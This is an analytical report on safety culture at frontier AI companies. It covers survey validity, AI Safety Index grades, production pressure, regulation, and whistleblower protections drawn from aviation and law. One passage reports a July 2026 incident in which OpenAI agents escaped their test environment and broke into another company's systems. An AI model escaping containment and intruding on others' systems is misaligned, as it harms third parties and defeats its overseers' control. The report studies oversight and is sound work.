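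Safety climate surveys can also lose predictive power within months. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, matched a survey of 7,467 employees at 42 sites of a chemical company with more than 14,000 incident records from the two years before and the two years after it. For fairly serious incidents, such as broken bones or damage costing over $10,000, the survey explained about 11 per cent of the variance in the following month, after allowing for the hazards of each site. When the researchers counted incidents over four months, it explained only 2 per cent. For minor incidents, the survey kept its modest predictive power for two years. The researchers concluded that companies should survey staff at least every quarter. They acknowledge that the monthly figures are shaky with only 42 sites, but companies can't assume that an annual survey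 will stay accurate all year.

The same survey did not predict near misses, even though they usually have the same causes as accidents. This is probably because the company could count only the near misses that people reported. Careless sites have more near misses, but careful sites report a larger share of theirs, so the two effects may cancel out.

### Cause and effect

None of these correlations proves that a good safety culture prevents accidents. Injuries can also affect how employees rate the culture, because those who have just seen a colleague injured will think less of their employer's commitment to safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. Past injuries predicted a site's safety climate slightly better (−0.29) than safety climate predicted future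 injuries (−0.24). *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006), which the Idaho National Laboratory produced for the NRC, tested the relationship in both directions for the same reason.

This objection applies to the nuclear study's 2010 figures because some of that year's shutdowns happened before the survey. It also applies in part to the 2011 figures, because a plant that ran badly in 2010 probably ran badly in 2011 as well, and the researchers did not adjust for earlier performance. Another factor, such as old equipment or an owner short of money, might also have affected both the survey answers and the later shutdowns.

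Studies that follow people over time disagree about how well safety climate predicts accidents. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers' Safety* cites one in which workers who reported more safety-climate problems had higher odds of reporting an accident two years later. But Jiang and colleagues found that the link was markedly weaker in studies that counted accidents after the survey, as one would expect if much of the correlation comes from accidents leading people to rate safety climate lower.

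An experiment is the best way to settle whether improving safety culture prevents accidents. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of attempts to reduce accidents, drawn from searches that ended in July 2015. In one trial, the psychologist Dov Zohar divided supervisors at an industrial plant into two groups, using a method close to random assignment, and worked with one group on how they supervised safety. Safety climate scores rose among that group's workers, and their odds of a minor injury fell to about a quarter of the odds for the other group's workers.

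This is evidence of cause, but it comes from a single plant and covers only minor injuries. Across all such trials, Dyreborg and colleagues found limited evidence of a small to moderate effect. They found no eligible study of an attempt to change safety culture in the deeper sense of people's shared assumptions. Engineering changes that removed a hazard worked better than other approaches, especially when they did not depend on workers choosing to use them. *Enhancing hospital safety* (2025) reports a strong link between safety climate and safety performance but calls for research to establish the cause.

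### Missing accidents and guarded answers

No researcher has tested these surveys against reactor meltdowns, because there have been too few. Morrow and colleagues used lesser events instead, some of which are only loosely related to disaster. An unplanned shutdown, for example, often means that the safety systems worked. Bergman and colleagues left out the gravest category of chemical incidents, which covers deaths and permanent disability, because four years of records contained too few to analyse. In hospitals, serious outcomes are common enough to study. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, a review of hospital research, lists a study of 30 intensive care units and 65,978 patients in which units whose staff had a better opinion of management had lower death rates. But this result may not apply to AI development, where the worst kind of accident has never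 happened.

Unreported injuries can also hide a real effect of safety climate. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or losing a bonus. If employees are most afraid to report injuries at the workplaces with the worst climates, those workplaces will look safer than they are, and the measured correlation between climate and injuries will be too weak.

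Fear affects survey answers as well. Carroll notes that employees ask themselves whether a survey is a genuine attempt to listen or a way to please regulators. Anonymity helps, but it doesn't remove the motive to protect the company, which is also financial for employees who own its shares. The problem would get worse if a regulator or large customer started to act on the scores, because managers could then coach staff or let them know which answers they hoped for. It is also unclear whether an average like the nuclear survey's 5.61 out of 7 should cause concern, because there is no established threshold for a healthy culture.

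### Too few AI companies to compare

A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, and there are not many of them. This makes it almost impossible to repeat the nuclear study on AI companies. The smallest correlation that counts as significant depends on the number of sites, *n*:

*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2)

Here *t* is a cut-off from standard statistical tables. For 63 sites and a two-sided 5 per cent test it is 2.00, so any correlation stronger than about 0.25 is significant. For six companies it is 2.78, and the correlation has to reach about 0.81. Culture would then have to explain two thirds of the differences between companies, far more than in any of the studies above. Even 13 sites are too few, because the correlation still has to reach about 0.55. Morrow and colleagues mention a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations in which the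 correlations had the expected sign but none was significant.

Suppose the true correlation between safety culture and accidents at AI companies is −0.37, the same as the correlation found for shutdowns in 2010. A study of six companies would have about a one in ten chance of detecting it, and researchers would need about 55 companies to have an 80 per cent chance. If the six companies did show a correlation of −0.37, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.91 to +0.63. That range is compatible with a very strong link between better scores and fewer accidents, but also with better scores going along with more accidents. The same arithmetic applies to any attempt to show that companies with better grades from outside assessments, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, have fewer accidents.

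Researchers could get around this small sample by comparing teams within a company, since a large company may have sixty of them. That would show whether teams with better scores make fewer mistakes, but it would not reveal a fault that all the teams share, such as a chief executive who always puts the launch date first. Repeated surveys of the same six companies would also help, but each repeat would add less information than surveying a new company, because a company's results in March and June are not independent.

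### What a score could show, and what to record first

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose in *Affirmative safety* that AI developers should have to prove to regulators that their risks are below set limits, and they include safety culture among the evidence developers could offer. One example limit is a 1 in 100,000 risk of a major global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. A survey score can't support a claim like that, because nobody knows how to turn "staff mostly agree that managers listen" into a probability of catastrophe. Survey scores are only weakly related even to ordinary accidents.

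Companies could use scores more modestly, to decide what to investigate. If half of a company's safety testers say they are afraid to delay a release, someone should find out why, whatever the company's average. The same applies if one team's score falls sharply between two quarterly surveys. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because employees have more reasons to hide problems than to invent them. According to Beus and colleagues, perceived management commitment predicts later injuries better than the other standard topics do, so an AI survey should ask about it. The survey should also ask about specific events, such as whether respondents have seen a release go ahead over a written objection.

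To learn whether the scores predict anything, a company would first need outcomes to compare them with. It can't wait for catastrophes, so it would have to keep records of lesser failures:

- Near misses, such as a safety test that someone ran on the wrong version of a model and noticed before release. The record should state how the problem came to light, because a rise in reports from staff may only mean that they have become more willing to report.
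- Overridden objections, with the name of whoever made the decision, the reasons, and what happened afterwards. A count of zero is ambiguous, since it could mean that managers listen or that nobody dares to object.
- Late test results, meaning required safety tests that finished, or that the decision-makers read, only after they had approved the release.

The best measure to start with is probably the number of test results that arrive after the company has approved a release. A computer can log both times, so the count doesn't depend on anyone being brave enough to speak up. The company should express all three measures as rates, for example per model release, or a year with many releases will look more dangerous than it was. It should also fix the definitions before the first survey, so nobody can adjust them later to suit the scores.

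## Safety culture in today's AI companies

Outsiders can't see how often managers at a frontier AI company override objections or approve a release before reading the test results. They have to judge its safety culture from its published policies, its answers to questionnaires, complaints from former employees, and the few incidents that become public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses much of this evidence to grade nine companies. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

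### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent every company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains on a scale from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points), though not every expert graded every domain. The experts graded against fixed standards, so all nine companies could have earned an A. Each domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the average of the domain scores.

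The last two columns below show the domains closest to safety culture.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
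| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

One passage of the Index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 points that a C+ is worth.

Small differences between the scores mean little. The experts could weigh the indicators in a domain as they saw fit, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. Some of the experts found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, so the Fs those companies received there may reflect a lack of information more than known misconduct. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing partly measure cooperation with the Institute or agreement with campaigners. One records whether the company completed the Institute's own survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists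 broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

### What the grades leave out

The Index mostly measures published policies and practices. One of the four governance indicators covers the company's legal structure, and the other three cover whistleblowing. One of those three is whether staff feel able to report concerns, but the Institute surveyed companies, not their employees, so it had to infer this from leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. The Institute acknowledges that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture", and that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

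Suppose two companies have identical release policies, and each discovers just before a release that a safety test used the wrong version of the model. One postpones the release and the other goes ahead. They would get the same grade unless somebody leaked what happened.

The Index is more useful on who can stop a release, because companies often put that in writing. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The Institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. The experts also found that Meta's framework gives the company's board no power over deployment decisions, and that xAI's doesn't define who decides. These gaps leave room for waivers like those NASA's booster manager signed before the Challenger disaster.

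### The argument from past disasters

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift in safety standards that preceded the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They attribute this drift to pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, information that doesn't reach the people who need it, and weakening outside checks. In these conditions, they argue, a company can complete every safety procedure and still normalise deviance, because its procedures gradually come to allow what they once would have stopped.

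Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well. The cases can show how drift leads to disaster, but not how often, since many organisations under the same pressures never have one. Barkett and colleagues accept this, and write of their evidence from AI companies that "consistency is not proof". Some of the four claims have much better support than others.

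### Pressure to release

Production pressure can affect a design, as it did at Boeing. When Airbus announced a new version of its rival aircraft, Boeing modified the 737 because designing a new plane would have taken longer and cost more. Larger engines changed how the 737 handled, so engineers added software that could push the nose down. They later gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and Boeing judged each change acceptable.

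People inside AI companies also say they are under pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. The pressure seems to have changed policy. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

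Barkett and colleagues go further and claim that the burden of proof has reversed, as it did on the night before Challenger's launch, so that people who want caution must now prove their case. Their evidence for this is weak. They mostly cite general works on AI competition, including a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which are not evidence of what happens in release meetings in 2026.

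Staffing offers a rough guide to a company's priorities. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) compared investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making models more powerful. By her count, as reported in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 (3.4 per cent) of the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, including about 200 at OpenAI but only two or three at xAI. Safety work has no agreed definition, so the total depends on which jobs are included. An engineer who builds a filter against misuse might count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another.

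The figure dates from March 2026 and is probably too low now, at least for Anthropic. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company said in November it was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months. Olson's count leaves about 170 safety staff for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, so this is a big change even if the two counts define safety work differently. But headcount doesn't measure authority, and a large safety team that managers can overrule may prevent less harm than a small one that can block a release.

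Anthropic says that competition can also improve safety, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but it's only his own observation. A leading company can also set a bad example. One of the experts behind the Index judged that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

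### Reassurance from past success

When a model passes its safety tests and causes no disaster after release, people come to trust both the model and the tests. Barkett and colleagues argue that each uneventful release makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next model, even though it will be more capable. NASA's managers reasoned similarly when shuttles with damaged seals kept returning safely.

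AI companies have good reason not to trust a clean safety record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the company's test environment and broke into another company's systems. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as evidence for their argument. It shows that a test setup can fail badly, but not that earlier successes had made anyone complacent. To establish that, we would need to know whether staff had seen smaller escapes and come to accept them.

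Anthropic's Amodei wrote publicly that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. The leading companies also test their current models instead of relying only on their past record. The Index credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with documented tests for dangerous capabilities in their current flagship models.

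A bigger problem is that the standards are vague. According to the Index, companies' safety frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds. Investigators could trace NASA's drift because engineers had measured the erosion in thousandths of an inch and written down how much they would accept. If a policy only forbids a model from giving "significant" help to someone building a weapon, managers can tolerate a little more help from each new model without breaking the rule, and nobody could easily prove afterwards that the standard had moved.

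### Information that does not travel

Safety researchers, product teams and executives have different incentives and see different information. Barkett and colleagues argue that warnings may therefore fail to reach or influence the people who decide on a release. Their main evidence is that safety researchers have resigned in public.

The best-known resignations are from 2024. OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. In less than a year, both its leaders resigned and the company disbanded it. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the resources OpenAI had promised. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Another group of people left AI companies in February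 2026, for varied reasons. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, including Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic.

These resignations show serious disagreement, but they are weak evidence that information failed to reach leaders. OpenAI's leaders presumably knew that the superalignment team wanted the resources they had promised it, and decided to spend them on something else. That looks more like production pressure. At NASA, by contrast, the head of the shuttle programme never heard about the engineers' objections.

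It's also hard to say how many resignations would be a bad sign. Researchers leave AI companies for many reasons, including better offers, so a few departures may be normal. But OpenAI once made employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, so some people with serious concerns may have left quietly. Counting resignations also misses employees who raised a concern, got no answer and stayed. The claim that information travels is therefore the hardest of the four to check from outside.

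### Weak outside checks

Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees acting on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Barkett and colleagues see a close parallel in AI, where companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have complied.

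The Index largely supports them. Its experts found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, which may make the testers less willing to criticise them. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. If a model can do harm before its public release, as the July incident suggests, that testing comes too late.

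There were hardly any outside checks on AI to begin with, so they haven't eroded, contrary to what Barkett and colleagues say. The FAA had decades of authority to lose, whereas AI companies are gradually accepting more scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic granted outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The White House accord signed later that month encourages similar steps across the industry.

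METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is awkward for a company whose chief executive wants the industry to slow down, so it is a good sign that the finding became public. However, Anthropic invited the review, and no law yet requires a less willing company to do the same.

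### Drift or deliberate choice

Barkett and colleagues suggest testing whether AI companies are drifting by collecting successive versions of their safety policies and checking what prompted each change. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising deviance, their policies should become more permissive after competitive events, such as a rival's release.

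Nobody has yet done this systematically, and the evidence so far is mixed. The weaker pause pledges look like drift, since companies cited their competitors when they loosened their rules, but Amodei's call to slow down looks like learning, because he attributes it to the faster pace of AI progress and to the July incident.

The test has a flaw, however. In Diane Vaughan's account of Challenger, managers did not notice that their standard was slipping. A company has noticed if it rewrites its policy, publishes the new version and explains that it will not stop unless its rivals do. Its leaders may be wrong, but their choice is deliberate. Training staff to recognise normalisation of deviance, which Barkett and colleagues recommend, would do little to reverse that choice. An arrangement that also bound the company's competitors would be more likely to work.

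### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Rojas adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Anthropic also will not use a new frontier model for research into more capable AI during the model's first 14 days.

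The delay may not slow AI progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime and can use the results when it trains the postponed model. Amodei expects this research to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Both may be right, since Amodei is talking about his company's own schedule and Lifland about when dangerous capabilities arrive.

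Lifland expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait. He estimates that if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The delay is stronger evidence about safety culture than the figure of two or three days suggests. Safety conflicted with the schedule, and a chief executive chose safety even though no accident had forced him to. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If production pressure always overrode safety, Anthropic would have started training in November.

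Still, outsiders can't check whether the company was otherwise ready to start in November. Anthropic also set the standard the model has to meet, and in January it will itself decide whether the work is good enough. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. A delay that lost the company its lead or a major customer would be a harder test.

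Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related criticism of Anthropic's earlier, temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His argument supports making commitments in advance, as software teams do with error budgets. Amodei's promise to extend the delay is a step in that direction, but he hasn't published a measure of success that others could use to check whether he kept it.

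### What the EU asks for

In the European Union, a regulator partly oversees AI companies' safety culture. The AI Act sets binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, says that developers of the most advanced models can rely on the Code's chapter on safety and security to comply.

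One provision of that chapter, Measure 8.3, deals with culture. Signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture", in words that the Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes in its own evidence on how companies manage risk. The people responsible for managing the gravest risks should take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. The Code gives examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, who can challenge decisions about risk.
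- Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that employees are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, the company acts on their reports, and it doesn't retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities.

The list shares much with the traits that the American nuclear industry looks for. But the items on it are only examples, so a company can sign the Code without meeting all of them. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can also decline to sign and show another way that it complies with the Act.

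The Commission checks compliance through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. But it mostly starts from documents that the companies write about themselves. In a template that METR (2025) drafted for these documents, healthy risk culture is one short heading between resources and incident response, and a company could fill it with a paragraph about its values.

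The Commission could learn more by asking for records of particular decisions, such as every safety test that managers waived in the past year. Even with good records, it's unclear what penalty a company could face for a poor safety culture, because Measure 8.3 doesn't define how poor the culture has to be to count as a breach.

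## Reporting incidents and protecting people who raise concerns

One or two employees often learn of a danger before anyone records it, when a regulator with the power to demand the company's records still could not find it there. Those employees have to decide whether to tell someone who can act. Aviation has spent fifty years making that decision easier. AI workers have had comparable protection only since 2026, and it has large gaps.

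### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines.

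The FAA, the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme the following spring but soon decided that NASA should receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA could keep reporters anonymous, so more information would come in. NASA also has expertise in aviation and can't fine pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

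NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Someone files it online or by post. Most reporters are pilots, cabin crew, controllers, mechanics or dispatchers, but anyone may report an incident or a hazard.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They look for urgent hazards and group together reports about the same event.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail, using the name and number on a strip at the top of the form.
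4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. The analysts also delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, though it has no authority to order a fix. In 2023, for example, it passed on a report that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle at one radio beacon. An FAA office replied that it expected to have the charts corrected by October.

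NASA says it usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although its table for February 2026 lists 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots filed just over half of those. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports. Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts.

These figures can't show whether flying is becoming safer, because people choose what to report. NASA credits the system with contributing to several safety rules, but accepts that no one can know how many accidents it has prevented. Small cases like the charts, where a report led directly to a correction, are better evidence.

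### Just culture, and whether it shields the careless

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crime or accident. NASA passes on reports about crimes and accidents with names attached, so a pilot who has crashed gains no protection by filing one. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller. It can then record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate (the American term for a licence) if four conditions hold:

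- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The returned strip provides that proof.

This is a legal form of just culture, which spares honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness and concealment. Companies that adopt it often ask whether a competent colleague in the same situation would probably have made the same mistake. If so, punishing one person leaves the cause of the mistake in place and teaches everyone else to keep quiet.

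The FAA's present conditions for waiving a penalty deal with most of the objection that just culture favors careless people. Langhorne Bond, who headed the FAA in the late 1970s, called an early version of the protection "blanket immunity". A pilot can now escape a penalty by filling in a form, but the finding stays on the pilot's record and rules out another waiver for five years, so repeat offenders get little benefit. And if nobody else knew about a mistake, the FAA could not have punished it anyway.

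Carelessness is harder to classify than a slip or a deliberate violation. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board agreed with a judge that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply. The firm called this a blow to the programme. The ruling does show that the waiver doesn't cover every violation that isn't deliberate, but pilots who can't predict how a judge will classify their mistake have less reason to report it. Some careless pilots probably do escape a penalty, but that seems a fair exchange for warnings that would otherwise never arrive.

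How well a reporting system protects people depends largely on who decides whether a mistake was honest. In aviation, the FAA applies published conditions and the pilot can appeal. In most companies a manager decides, and it may suit the manager to blame an engineer rather than admit the team was understaffed.

### When managers don't want to hear

The professional body BCS surveyed 1,304 IT professionals about ethics in 2023. According to Tech Monitor, 19 per cent (about 248 people) had faced an ethical challenge in the past year while deploying a high-stakes system. Of those, 41 per cent said their organisation gave them no support, and just over a third had informal support, such as a conversation with a manager.

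Tech Monitor also reports that 13 per cent of "respondents" said their organisation had threatened them with disciplinary action or dismissal for raising concerns. It isn't clear whether this means 13 per cent of everyone surveyed, which is 170 people, or 13 per cent of the 248 who had met a challenge, which is about 32 people, or 2.5 per cent of the whole sample. The smaller figure is more likely, since 170 is more than two thirds of the number who had met a challenge at all. One manager told BCS that the employer "threatened my job if I did it again".

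The survey covered IT in general rather than AI development, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Still, 32 threats are enough to explain why some colleagues would keep quiet. Turner reports in *BCS Warns Against ‘AI Version’ of Post Office Scandal* that BCS responded by calling for clear whistleblowing routes, alongside its proposals for registering AI professionals.

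Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger outside the usual chain of command, for instance to a regulator or a journalist. It is usually a last resort because it can end a career. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

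That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious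 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An employee who feared that a chatbot was encouraging a few vulnerable users to harm themselves would not be protected on this ground.

Below the threshold, SB 53 still protects the same employees when they report a breach of the act's own safety rules. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they criticise the threshold and write that the act protects safety disclosures only above it. One of the act's rules requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework clearly requires tests on the version of a model that customers will get, the engineer who discovers that her team tested the wrong version could report it without showing that anyone might die, though a vague framework would give her much less to report.

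The larger gap is that the special protections apply only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's computers and sees the same test log is not covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a breach of the act. Late amendments also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises such changes for narrowing eligibility.

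The act protects reports made outside the company to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, but not disclosures to journalists or independent researchers. It also does not protect reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least every quarter, except any that accuse them. Under this rule at NASA in 1986, the engineers' objections to launching Challenger could still have arrived too late, but the rule would have been much better suited to the warnings about damaged seals, which built up more slowly.

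Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Under SB 53, a covered employee in such a dispute has to show only that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

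### European law and the federal bill

European Union law has protected people who report AI Act breaches from retaliation since 2 August 2026. Before then, people who used the European Commission's reporting tool had to rely mainly on confidentiality, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People who use the tool can expect feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

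According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the AI Act, the EU rules protect more kinds of worker than SB 53 does, including contractors and suppliers, but some member states may be slow to apply them. A bigger limitation for frontier AI is that protection depends on having a contract under EU law, as the whistleblower support group AIWI points out. A researcher in San Francisco can use the Commission's reporting tool but may have no European protection against being fired for it. The tool also accepts reports about any activity that could endanger health or public trust, but the protection is for people who report violations of EU law, so some people who make the reports the Commission invites may not be protected.

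The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would protect anyone who reasonably believes that an employer has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues note that this standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe for it to apply.

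An employee who won a case could get their job back, with double back pay. No contract could waive these rights, so a company could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from going to the authorities. But the bill does not cover disclosures to the press, so it would not give Kokotajlo and his colleagues the freedom they wanted to warn the public.

| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
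|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection? | Employees who handle the gravest risks | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Does it cover dangers that break no law? | Only catastrophic ones | Not clearly | Yes, if "substantial and specific" |
| Does it cover going to the press? | No | Not through the Commission's tool | No |
| Status in 2026 | In force since January | In force since August | Not law at the latest report, in August |

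The bill has support from both parties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 organisations have endorsed it. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which tracks the bill, showed in June 2026 that it had not moved since its referral to committee thirteen months earlier. Also in June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues considered this the bill's best chance of reaching a vote.

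### Speaking together

Whistleblower laws are designed for people with information about a particular danger, and they offer little to employees who think the whole industry is moving too fast. Those employees can issue joint statements instead, as they did in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it that month, compared with thirteen signatories for the 2024 letter, and others have joined since.

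A company can't easily dismiss hundreds of its own researchers, and the signatories revealed no secrets that it could sue over. But without such secrets, an official can't learn from the statement which safety test failed. The statement also wasn't a very hard test of whether staff can disagree with their employers, because Anthropic's Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in September, though it's unclear whether the statement influenced him.

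### What an AI near-miss system would need

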